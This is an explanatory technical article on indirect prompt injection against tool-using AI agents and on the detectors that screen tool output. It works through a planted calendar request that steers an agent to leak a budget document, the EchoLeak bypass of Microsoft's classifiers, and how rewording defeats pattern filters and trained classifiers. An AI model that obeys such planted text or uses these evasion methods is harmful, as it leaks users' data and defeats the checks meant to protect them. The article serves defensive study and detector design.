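# Reworded indirect prompt injection and the detectors that screen content before an AI agent uses its tools

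## How text in a tool's output can steer an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by calling tools, such as an email search, a calendar lookup or a web browser, and reading what they return. This tool output often contains text that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote. Anyone can send an email, for example, and any marketplace seller can write a product description. Indirect prompt injection is text that an outsider places in such content to get the agent to do something the user did not ask for. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes two main kinds of damage: the agent passes the user's data to the attacker, or it uses the user's permissions to take actions the user never intended. Microsoft also lists the technique among the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

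Some defences use a detector, meaning any component that labels a piece of text, or an action the agent proposes, as injected or harmless. The information available to a detector depends on when it runs in the agent's working cycle.

### One pass through the agent loop

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle most agents follow, in which the agent calls a tool, adds the output to its context, and then decides on the next step. The context is all the text the model takes as input when it produces its next words. Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday morning.

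1. The program around the model puts the user's request into the context, after the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, here a calendar search for Thursday's project meeting.
3. The program runs the search and gets back an event record with a title, a time, a guest list and a free-text description.
4. The program appends the record to the context.
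5. The model produces its next action from everything the context now holds. Normally this is a call that changes the event's time. The cycle then repeats until the model writes a reply to the user in place of another tool call.

Now suppose that someone outside the company sent the invitation and added a request below the agenda in the event description, asking the reader to share the project's budget document with an outside address. At step 5, the model may respond by calling the file-sharing tool. The call succeeds because the agent acts with the user's permissions. The agent may also move the meeting and report that it has done so, which gives the user little reason to look further.

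The outsider needed only the description field, a normal part of a calendar invitation, and did not have to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the calendar software. The request can also take effect later, because each tool output normally stays in the context for the rest of the task. A description that the agent reads at its second tool call can still influence its tenth.

### Why the context does not separate data from instructions

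In the typical application that Microsoft describes, the program joins external text to the user's prompt and gives the model the combined text as input. Developers try to keep the parts distinct by wrapping each one in role tags, which mark whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to give tool output less authority than the user's words. But role tags are also part of the input, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. No mechanism outside the model stops it from treating tool output as an instruction.

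Older software does have such mechanisms. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, point to two of them: the techniques that databases adopted against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, and the ability of processors to mark regions of memory as not executable. Language models have no equivalent, and Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far a given model falls short. Take a task prompt *s*, a piece of data *d* and a short probe *x*, which is a harmless extra request. Run the model *g* once with the probe among the instructions and once with the probe inside the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

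sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two output distributions are, and E is the average over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that concatenated its two inputs would score zero.

Nobody can compute D directly for a commercial model, so Zverev and colleagues insert a probe question and check the output for its answer. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks for the collective noun for crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of analysing it. The practical score uses only the probes that a model answers when they appear in its instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data. On a set of 9,160 such tests, no model reached high separation. Careful prompting and further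 training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old and their scores are outdated, but the definition is still useful.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four open models to identify which role a model assigns to text. The training data consisted of identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only how a tag changes the model's internal state. The researchers then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. The classifiers still gave the "user" role a probability of 76–88% and the "tool" role never more than 20%. The models therefore represented text that sounded like a user's as a user's, even when it was tagged as tool output.

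This finding may not hold for larger models, since the four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. It also concerns the models' internal states, which may not lead to actions. In practice, models resist many injections. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injected command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it in at most 2% of runs. They attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks rather than tracking where text came from. If they are right, attackers have a reason to try unfamiliar wording.

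### Direct injection, jailbreaks and Microsoft's XPIA

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or emails, an attacker can reach other people's sessions by leaving text where the application will find it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the GPT-4 version of Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

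A user who types text meant to override the developer's instructions is carrying out a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and has typed something innocent. The test procedure in Microsoft's *XPIA*, a guide to a framework for testing agents, reflects this by always starting the agent with a harmless prompt and placing the attack in the data.

A jailbreak, by contrast, aims to get a model to produce material that its safety training should make it refuse, and the user is usually the one attempting it. An injected text can contain a jailbreak, but the one in the meeting example does not need to. Sharing a budget document is an ordinary request, so a filter built to stop requests for malware or weapons would let it through. That would be right if the user had made the request, but here it came from the injected text. Zverev and colleagues make the general point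 that training a model to reject harmful prompts does not address a problem that depends on an instruction's source.

Microsoft often calls indirect prompt injection XPIA, an abbreviation it expands in two ways to refer to the same attack. Shao (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*, wrote of "Cross-Domain Prompt Injection Attacks", which can arise whenever an application processes information that neither its developer nor its user directly wrote. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) also calls the indirect kind "cross-domain prompt injection or XPIA". Three weeks later, in a post on securing the same protocol for connecting models to tools, Microsoft (2025) wrote "Cross-Prompt Injection (XPIA)". "Cross-prompt" also appears in a post on the poisoning of AI assistants' memory by Microsoft (2026) and on the Windows support page *Experimental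 Agentic Features*, while Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry evaluation tools uses "cross-domain".

### Three places for a check

Between the outsider's event description and the shared budget document there are three points at which a defender can intervene.

A detector can examine incoming text, such as the event record, after the calendar returns it and before the program adds it to the context. If the detector flags the record, in Liu's account the deployment either drops it or stops the task and asks a person. The detector is usually a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples that gives each text an injection score. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial product of this type. Most such classifiers have to recognise an injection from the tool output alone, without the user's request. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to judge whether something is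 the result of an injection, can do the same job using the user's request as well.

In a paraphrasing defence, the defender has a second model paraphrase the event record and gives the agent the paraphrase instead of the original. The defender hopes this will keep the time, the place and the guest list but remove the phrasing that made the outsider's request effective. However, a faithful paraphrase of the description may well preserve the request to share the document, and a loose one may lose the room number.

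**The proposed tool call.** The program can also pause after the model has written its next action, and compare that action with the user's request before carrying it out. The user asked to move a meeting, and sharing a budget document is not part of that request, however the outsider worded the description. A person can also do the checking. In Microsoft's example, Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Checking tool calls does not stop an injection that only changes what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary of the agenda.

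A deployment can combine these checks. Injected text then has to get past each one, but the user has to deal with false alarms from all of them.

### The rates, worked through once

Suppose a team tests a detector on 1,000 harmless tool outputs and 100 injected ones. The detector flags 10 of the harmless outputs and 70 of the injected ones. The remaining 30 injected outputs reach the agent, which does what the attacker wanted in 15 of those cases.

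| Rate | What it counts | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | harmless outputs that the detector flags | 10 of 1,000 = 1% |
| Detection rate | injected outputs that the detector flags | 70 of 100 = 70% |
| Bypass rate | injected outputs that the detector lets through | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Attack success rate | attacks after which the agent does what the attacker wanted, with all defences running | 15 of 100 = 15% |

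A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack. With a classifier, the operator chooses a threshold for the injection score, and lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. This detector's full result is therefore 70% detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If false alarms are independent, a harmless task that involves ten tool outputs has nearly a 10% chance of triggering at least one. Injected outputs are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a test. If one output in 1,000 carries an injection, then 100,000 outputs produce 70 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Liu argues for comparing detectors at a low false-positive rate because a deployed detector screens far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

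The attack success rate depends on the agent as much as on the detector. If a detector has a 30% bypass rate, the attack success rate is 30% for an agent that follows every injection it reads and 3% for an agent that follows a tenth of them. A low attack success rate can therefore come from a weak detector in front of a resistant model. It isn't safe to multiply a bypass rate from one study by the rate at which an agent followed injections in another, because the attacks that get past a detector may not be typical. For example, a request vague enough to avoid detection might also be too vague for the agent to act on.

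These numbers apply only to the attacks tested. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, can achieve a higher bypass rate.

### AgentDojo and BIPIA

Much of the published evidence on detectors comes from two public collections of tasks and attacks. One is AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which runs an agent through simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. Its first version has 97 user tasks, and pairing each with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary program code then checks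 the environment to see what the agent did, such as whether it sent the email or transferred the money.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the BIPIA benchmark. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news. It places 250 attacker instructions, half of them reserved for testing, at the start, middle or end of the external text, which yields 86,250 test prompts.

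The meeting example would fit easily into AgentDojo, whose office environment has calendar, email and cloud-storage tools. Each BIPIA test is one prompt and one response with no agent loop, so an attack succeeds by changing what the model writes, and a detector has no tool call to check. The text to screen in BIPIA is mostly emails, articles and tables, rather than the structured records that tools return in AgentDojo.

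## Rewording, pattern filters and what a detector should look for

The outsider in the meeting example could have worded the request for the budget document as a blunt order to the software, a polite note to a colleague, or one line in a list of things to do before the meeting. If the agent shares the document in every case, the outsider can choose the wording that a detector is least likely to flag.

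### What counts as rewording

An attacker rewords an injected text by changing its wording while keeping its effect on the agent. Suppose an injected text *t* gets an agent to take some action during a task. Another text *t′* is a rewording of *t* if it is ordinary prose in the same language, differs from *t* in its words or phrasing, and gets the agent to take the same action during the same task about as often.

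A version counts as a rewording if it gets the agent to take the same action, even if it reads quite differently. For example, a remark that someone at the outside address is still waiting for the document counts if the agent responds by sharing it. A version that the agent ignores does not count, even if it means the same to a human reader.

Attackers can also encode a request, which keeps the words but changes the characters, for instance by swapping in look-alike letters from another alphabet. The defender can often reverse the encoding and run the same filter on the result. Translating a request defeats rules written for English, but the defender can translate it back before checking it. A program creates a machine-optimised string by making many small changes to a text and keeping those that bring the model closer to a chosen output. Such a string tends to contain sequences that no person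 would write, so a detector can look for text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. None of these countermeasures helps against a reworded request, because it looks like the prose around it.

### How pattern filters work

The simplest pattern filter is a keyword rule, which flags any text that contains a listed word or phrase. A regular expression can match many different strings that fit one pattern. For example, one could match "share", "send" or "forward" followed within five words by "budget" or "costs". It would flag "please forward the revised budget" and miss "could Dana get a copy of the spending plan". Rules for prompt injection mostly target phrases that recur in published attacks, such as commands to drop earlier instructions.

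Similarity search uses a store of known attacks in place of rules. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The filter then compares the list *u* for a new text with the list *v* for each stored attack:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The filter flags the text if its highest similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold. This can catch a close variant that shares few words with the original. But embeddings also reflect subject matter, so a long email about budgets that contains a single reworded request may be closer to other emails about budgets than to any stored attack.

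Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a method that falls between the two. It takes an algorithm that biologists use to find the best-matching stretch of two genetic sequences, even where one has substitutions or extra items, and applies it to words. An exact match adds 3 points, a match between listed synonyms adds 2, and a mismatch or skipped word subtracts 1. The filter compares each text with 187 stored attack phrases, using 15 groups of synonyms, and flags it if the scaled score exceeds 0.6.

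Suppose the store held "share the budget document", with "share" and "send" in one synonym group and "document" and "file" in another. A perfect copy scores 12. "Send the latest budget file" scores 2 + 3 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 9, or 0.75 of the maximum, and the filter flags it. "Get Dana the spending plan" matches only on "the", so it scores 3, or 0.25 of the maximum, and passes.

Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, the open-source tool that includes this method, and tested the method together with the tool's 26 rule-based detectors. The results therefore come from the tool's own developer.

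| Collection | Detection, rules only | Detection, rules and alignment | False positives, rules only | False positives, rules and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 (2%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 (98%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | no harmless items | no harmless items |
| AgentDojo task texts | 17 of 35 (49%) | 18 of 35 (51%) | 11 of 97 (11%) | 14 of 97 (14%) |
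| NotInject | no injected items | no injected items | 3 of 339 (0.9%) | 13 of 339 (3.8%) |

The same rules caught 98% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails that contestants submitted to a public challenge, and 2% of those in deepset. Munirathinam attributes the difference to wording. Most of the LLMail-Inject emails use familiar phrases to override the model's instructions, while most attacks in deepset are reworded.

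A further test ran the rules alone on 8,276 attacks from three other collections. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only about 37% of indirect injections that looked like a legitimate request and contained no override phrase. One of the collections, InjecAgent, allows a nearly controlled comparison because it has a base version of its attacks and an enhanced version with an override phrase. The rules caught 38.8% of the base attacks that aim at direct harm and at least 78.5% of the enhanced ones. Munirathinam reports only eight harmless prompts for this test, none of which the rules flagged, so the test gives little idea of the false-positive rate.

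### The argument against relying on patterns

These results fit a general argument with four premises:

1. A pattern filter's decision depends on surface features of a text, such as which words it contains and how closely they match stored examples.
2. The agent's action depends mainly on what the text means.
3. One request has indefinitely many wordings.
4. Rules broad enough to cover those wordings also match ordinary text.

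If all four are true, every pattern filter with a tolerable false-positive rate will miss some wording of the request that still works.

Writing style is also a surface feature. Another prompt-shield detector measures abrupt changes of style within a document, on the theory that an injection has a different author from the text around it. On Munirathinam's first set of test documents, which placed shouted commands in calm business prose, adding this detector to the rules raised detection from 24 of 30 injections to all 30, with no false positives. On a second set, where Munirathinam matched the tone of the injected sentences to their surroundings, the style detector alone caught none of 30 injections and flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents. Similarity search depends less on surface features, since embeddings capture some meaning.

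Agents are meant to respond to meaning, and an assistant that acted only on set phrases would be of little use. Wording still has some influence on them. Ye and colleagues suggest that models resist familiar attacks because they recognise them. If so, a reworded request may be more likely to succeed against the agent as well as the filter.

A request with eight words or phrases that can each be worded in five ways has 5⁸ = 390,625 versions, even before the attacker changes the order, the tone or the person addressed. But a single regular expression can match infinitely many strings, so the number of versions isn't enough to show that rewording defeats pattern filters. That argument also depends on the claim that broad rules catch ordinary text.

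Matching synonyms raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that use words common in attacks. The new false alarms included prompts such as a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration. Munirathinam also ran the rules on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful user requests and harmless counterparts. The rules flagged 56 of the 176 harmless requests and only 44 of the 176 harmful ones. AgentHarm does not test for injections, so the low detection rate is not a failure of the tool, but the false alarms show how often ordinary administrative requests contain the verbs and nouns in the rules.

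Munirathinam tested the conclusion with an attacker who had read the published synonym list. The alignment method caught 19 of 20 attacks in their usual wording and none of 20 versions that used synonyms outside the list. The test was small, and no agent read the new versions, so the only evidence that they would still have worked is Munirathinam's judgement that they meant the same as the originals.

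Rewording did not always work so well. On the second set of business documents, the rules, the alignment method and the style detector together caught 22 of 30 injections at a 10% false-positive rate. They caught all 18 requests to leak data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 4 of the 12 attempts to override or reveal the model's instructions. Some requests may have parts that are hard to reword. For example, a request to send data outside the company normally has to include a destination. But outside addresses are also common in ordinary email, so a filter cannot flag them all.

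Even without rewording, an injection can have exactly the same text as a legitimate request. For example, an event description that asks guests to send the budget to the auditors could be a routine reminder from the finance department or an outsider's injection. No detector that works from the text alone can tell these two cases apart, however it represents meaning.

### Attackers who reuse known phrases

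The argument matters less if attackers rarely reword their injections, and the LLMail-Inject result gives some support for thinking they rarely do. The contestants had a strong incentive to be inventive, yet 98% of the sampled emails triggered rules that prompt-shield already had. Pattern filters are also fast, and an operator can see exactly which rule caused an alarm.

However, the 98% is a share of all attempts, including those that would fail without a filter, so it can overstate the filter's value. If models tend to resist familiar attacks, a pattern filter mostly removes emails that the agent would have ignored anyway. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 attacks use familiar phrases and 20 are reworded, and that the agent follows 2% of the familiar attacks and half of the reworded ones. Without a filter, about 30 attacks succeed. A filter that catches every familiar attack and no reworded one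 has a 98% detection rate, but 10 attacks still succeed, so it prevents only about two-thirds of the successful attacks.

Attackers also differ in how much effort they will make. Someone who leaves the same text on thousands of web pages may not care that most filters catch it, while someone after one company's documents has reason to try many versions. A pattern filter takes little compute and is worth having as a first check against common attacks, but it offers little protection against an attacker with a particular target.

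### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, leak a user's confidential data by sending that user an email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

To answer a question, Copilot first retrieves relevant material from the user's mailbox and the organisation's files. If the attacker's email appeared relevant, Copilot could retrieve it along with internal documents and follow the request it contained. The resulting reply carried confidential data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had placed XPIA classifiers in front of the model to stop such emails. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports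 that the researchers got past them by writing the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

After getting past the classifiers, the attack relied on gaps in Microsoft's controls over the links and images that a reply could contain. Without those gaps, Copilot could still have followed the request in the email, but the data would not have left the company in this way.

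Aim reported the vulnerability to Microsoft after finding it in January. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability became public on June 11, 2025, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3, or critical. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers.

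Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, though not impossible, because a reader could easily think the instructions are meant for the recipient. Ravia also blames a shortage of good training examples from real attacks. Willison (2025) was not surprised by the bypass and wrote, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, that such classifiers are easy to defeat.

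Microsoft says in its documentation that its XPIA classifiers detect and block injections at multiple layers, and it has also said that Copilot ignores compromised instructions in retrieved data once it detects an attack. The published accounts of EchoLeak do not give the design, training data, threshold, detection rate or false-positive rate of the classifier that failed. Reddy and Gujral state that this classifier would have flagged a blunt command addressed to Copilot, but they report no test of one, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how much difference the wording made.

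It is also unclear whether Microsoft retrained the classifier. Reddy and Gujral describe changes only to other controls. Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming content, and organisations can now reportedly restrict its use of outside messages.

Microsoft has since extended both approaches. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a detector in Defender for Office 365, its email security product, that automatically quarantines messages it identifies with high confidence as injections. The same month, Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) described a policy that administrators can use to stop Copilot from processing external email. Rewording an injection does not get it past this policy, because the policy blocks email based on where it came from. However, the policy also prevents Copilot from helping with legitimate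 messages from customers and suppliers.

### Four tests a detector could apply

An organisation that wants its agent to read outside messages needs a detector that looks for features of an injection that rewording doesn't change. The detector could check whether a text contains an instruction, addresses an AI, conflicts with the user's request, or changes what the agent does.

Existing detectors typically classify any input that contains an instruction as malicious, according to *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Such a detector can miss an injection that consists entirely of statements. For example, the event description might say that the guest at the outside address is the only one who has not yet received the budget document, and an agent trained to be helpful might send it. The detector would also flag harmless advice. In Jia and colleagues' example, a writing assistant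 calls a grammar checker and gets back suggestions such as "use active voice for clarity", which are instructions the user wants it to follow.

A detector that looks for text addressed to an AI would have missed the EchoLeak email, and it would wrongly flag an IT department's notice that includes sample prompts to get employees started with Copilot.

An attacker can defeat either test just by rewording the injected text, such as by turning an order into a statement or addressing a person instead of the agent. Rewording less easily hides a conflict with the user's request, such as when the user asks the agent to move a meeting and the injected text tries to get it to share the budget document.

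This test depends on how fully the user's request specifies the task. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the organiser needs before Friday, sharing the budget document arguably falls within the request, and the detector would miss the injection. The detector could also flag a harmless calendar message telling the agent to get the room owner's permission before changing the booking, because the user never mentioned the owner, even though the agent needs that permission to move the meeting.

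The last option is to run the agent's next step with and without the text and flag the text if the action changes. This would catch the request to share the budget in any wording that worked at that step. It would miss an injected instruction to add an outside guest to next month's invitation if that instruction doesn't change the current step. It would also cause far too many false alarms, because useful tool output is supposed to change what the agent does. If the calendar shows that a guest is away on Friday, the agent should suggest another day. Defences that check proposed tool calls use a narrower test, which is whether the user's request justifies the action.

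Comparing text with the user's request therefore looks like the most promising of the four ways to screen it. The detector needs to have that request and judge how the text relates to it.

### AlignSentinel's three labels

Jia and colleagues build this comparison into their labels. They define the labels in terms of an input *x*, such as a tool output, and a higher-priority instruction *s* that sets the intended task. For a tool output, *s* is the user's request.

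| Label | Definition | Example when the user asks to move a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instruction | *x* contains an instruction that attempts to override the task in *s* | a request to share the budget document with an outsider |
| Aligned instruction | *x* contains an instruction consistent with the task in *s* | a reminder to notify all guests of the new time |
| Non-instruction | *x* neither reinforces nor contradicts *s* | the guest list |

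Only misaligned instructions count as injections, so the grammar checker's advice no longer triggers an alarm. The definitions do not cover every case, however. The statement about the guest without a budget document contains no explicit instruction, so a labeller could reasonably put it under the last heading.

AlignSentinel assigns the labels from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token in the input draws on each other token. In a model with *L* layers and *H* attention heads per layer, each pairing of a token *i* in the tool output with a token *j* in the user's request yields a vector **z**ᵢⱼ of *L* × *H* weights. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these vectors over all pairs and gives the result to a small classifier:

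**z̄** = (1 / (|*x*| · |*s*|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ **z**ᵢⱼ

A second version transforms each vector before averaging, which preserves more detail about individual tokens and generally gives better results. The method relies on Jia and colleagues' observation that attention to the user's request is weaker from misaligned text than from harmless text. A version they trained with only two labels, injected and harmless, detected injections less well. They argue that aligned and misaligned instructions can have similar wording but opposite meanings, so training the classifier on the distinction helps.

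To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o generate data for 80 agents in eight domains, with about 400 tool outputs per agent. They trained on eight of the ten agents in each domain and tested on the other two. The better version detected an average of 97–98% of injections across the domains at a 1% false-positive rate on each of three open models. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, flagged almost no harmless outputs in the same data but detected at most 30% of injections in any domain.

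Training on relevant examples may explain more of that difference than the three labels do. A two-label detector by Chen and colleagues, trained on the same data, detected 83% to 100% of injections, depending on the domain, with false-positive rates of at most 3%. GPT-4o generated both the training and the test data, so the two may share phrasing that real attackers don't use. However, AlignSentinel made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, a benchmark from another group, which is some evidence against this concern.

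Jia and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who used machine-optimised strings to target the model and the detector at once. The detector missed slightly more attacks, but those attacks became much less effective against the model. This test did not involve rewording, so it does not show how AlignSentinel would perform against fluent text that an attacker has revised until it passes. The method also needs the model's attention weights, which companies that offer models only through an online service do not normally give customers.

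### PromptSleuth and detection by intent

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) try to remove the wording before making the comparison. They argue that attacks vary in form but always add an unauthorised task, so a detector should identify the tasks and check whether they belong. Their system, also called PromptSleuth, prompts a general language model to do this in three steps.

1. The model summarises the tasks in the trusted prompt and in the untrusted text, using two to five words for each, such as "send email".
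2. It labels each pairing of a trusted and an untrusted task as related or unrelated.
3. It groups the related tasks together. If any untrusted task is left outside the group, the system reports an injection.

In the meeting example, "share document" would remain outside the group around "move meeting", whether the outsider phrased it as an order or a polite reminder. PromptSleuth's threat model is slightly different, because it assumes that the attacker types into the user's prompt and that the developer's instructions define the permitted tasks. To screen a tool output, a deployment would have to compare that output with the user's request.

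Wang and colleagues tested two versions, one based on GPT-4.1-mini and the other on GPT-5-mini. They compared them with DataSentinel, a model fine-tuned to detect injections, and PromptArmor, which prompts a general language model to find them. They ran the tests on AgentDojo and PromptSleuth-Bench, their own collection, which adds new attack techniques and multi-task prompts.

| Detector | AgentDojo: detection | AgentDojo: false positives | PromptSleuth-Bench: detection | PromptSleuth-Bench: false positives |
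|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 51.2% | 0.01% | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| PromptArmor | 88.3% | 3.6% | 91.8% | 9.3% |
| PromptSleuth, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 2.9% | 99.9% | 14.5% |
| PromptSleuth, GPT-5-mini | 96.6% | 2.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The AgentDojo results are the better guide, because Wang and colleagues designed the other collection alongside their detector. Even there, the test was static.

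PromptSleuth depends heavily on the quality of its summaries. The GPT-4.1-mini version's 14.5% false-positive rate came mainly from prompts with several tasks, where the model misclassified task-like passages in the data as tasks to carry out. An agent makes a similar error when it follows an injection. GPT-5-mini nearly eliminated these errors but took an average of 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 1.8 seconds for GPT-4.1-mini. An agent that reads ten tool outputs in turn would wait more than two minutes for GPT-5-mini's checks.

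Summaries this short can also omit the difference between the user's task and the attacker's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PromptSleuth struggles with some AgentDojo cases, such as booking the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest, because the two tasks are nearly identical in meaning. A longer summary could keep the price, but it would also keep more of the attacker's wording. A detailed summary also doesn't help when the user left the detail open. The user in the meeting example asked only for Friday morning, so an outsider who wanted to keep people away could suggest 6 a.m. in the event description, and the new time would still match the user's request.

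## Classifiers trained on examples of injected text

A developer can train a classifier without listing phrases or synonyms. The developer collects texts labelled as injected or harmless, and training adjusts a small model until its scores agree with the labels. Developers hope the model learns what injections have in common, so that it can detect a request in wording that was not in the training examples, but what it learns depends on those examples.

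### From a tool output to a score

Suppose the calendar returns the event record with the outsider's request in its description. The classifier processes the record in four steps.

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several.
2. An encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises every list in light of the others over a series of layers. By the last layer, the numbers for "share" also reflect which document the sentence mentions and who would receive it.
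3. A final layer reads a summary of the whole text and produces two numbers, *a* for "injected" and *b* for "harmless". The injection score is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which always lies between 0 and 1.
4. The program compares the score with the threshold and flags the text if the score is higher.

If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −0.5, the score is 0.88. The program flags the record at the usual threshold of 0.5 but passes it at 0.9.

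Most of the older open classifiers build on DeBERTa, Microsoft's family of encoders. They are fast because they score text without generating any. Meta's larger model takes about 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre processor, while PromptSleuth needed 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini.

An encoder can read only a limited number of tokens at once, often 512, which is less than a page of dense prose. Some deployments cut off everything after the limit, so a request further down is never scored. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for its larger classifier, recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The program can then use the highest segment score.

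Splitting a long text into segments lets the classifier check all of it, but each segment is another chance for a false alarm. A 2,000-token web page split into four segments gives four chances instead of one. A segment boundary can also cut an injected request in two. Sheltron, one of the 2026 models, makes this less likely by using overlapping windows.

### The main open models

Liu compiled the sizes and the known training data of fifteen open detectors. Six of them are the most relevant here.

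| Model | Released | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 184 million | not public |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta), two sizes | 2025 | 279 million and 71 million | open collections of harmless text and attacks, plus Meta's own synthetic attacks; the full set is not public |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 184 million | public; 20 open collections plus a small generated set |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 68 million | agent inputs, according to its documentation |
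| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 308 million | not public; its documentation reports a test on attacks from AgentDojo |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 308 million | public collections, including five with injections planted in documents and tool responses |

Meta calls its two models 86M and 22M because it leaves out the table that stores the starting numbers for each token.

The 2026 models differ from the earlier ones mainly in their training data and input, and they are not consistently larger. ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard were trained mostly on prompts and documents, whereas Horizon-Labs was also trained on records like those a tool returns. Sheltron takes an extra token that marks the text's source, such as a tool result.

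### Prompt Guard 2's narrower target

Meta's first Prompt Guard was meant to flag any text that might divert a model from its task. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that this caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. They narrowed the criterion for version 2, which is part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall security toolkit. It labels a text malicious if the text contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would do harm or succeed.

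A polite request for the budget document in an event description does not explicitly override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to flag it. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe the attacks it targets as explicit, repetitive and rich in patterns, and recommend a separate check on the agent's reasoning to catch subtler ones. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore quite close to a pattern filter that learns its patterns from examples. It should recognise more variations than a written list of patterns would, but Meta has largely given up on using it to recognise intent.

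Version 2 is a large improvement within that narrower target. Meta tested both versions on a private set of direct attacks, drawn from collections it had not used in training. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate in English rose from 21.2% to 97.5% for the larger model, and the smaller one reached 88.7%. The AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 according to Meta, though the LlamaFirewall paper gives the second figure as 0.98. The first version already ranked attacks above most harmless texts, but enough harmless texts scored near the top that a threshold strict enough for a 1% false-positive rate missed most of the attacks.

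Meta credits a change in the training objective. Ordinary training reduces a loss, to which each text adds −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. The model can keep reducing this loss by raising *p* on harmless examples it already labels correctly. Meta added a penalty for raw outputs that are too large on harmless text, which makes the model less likely to fit those examples too closely.

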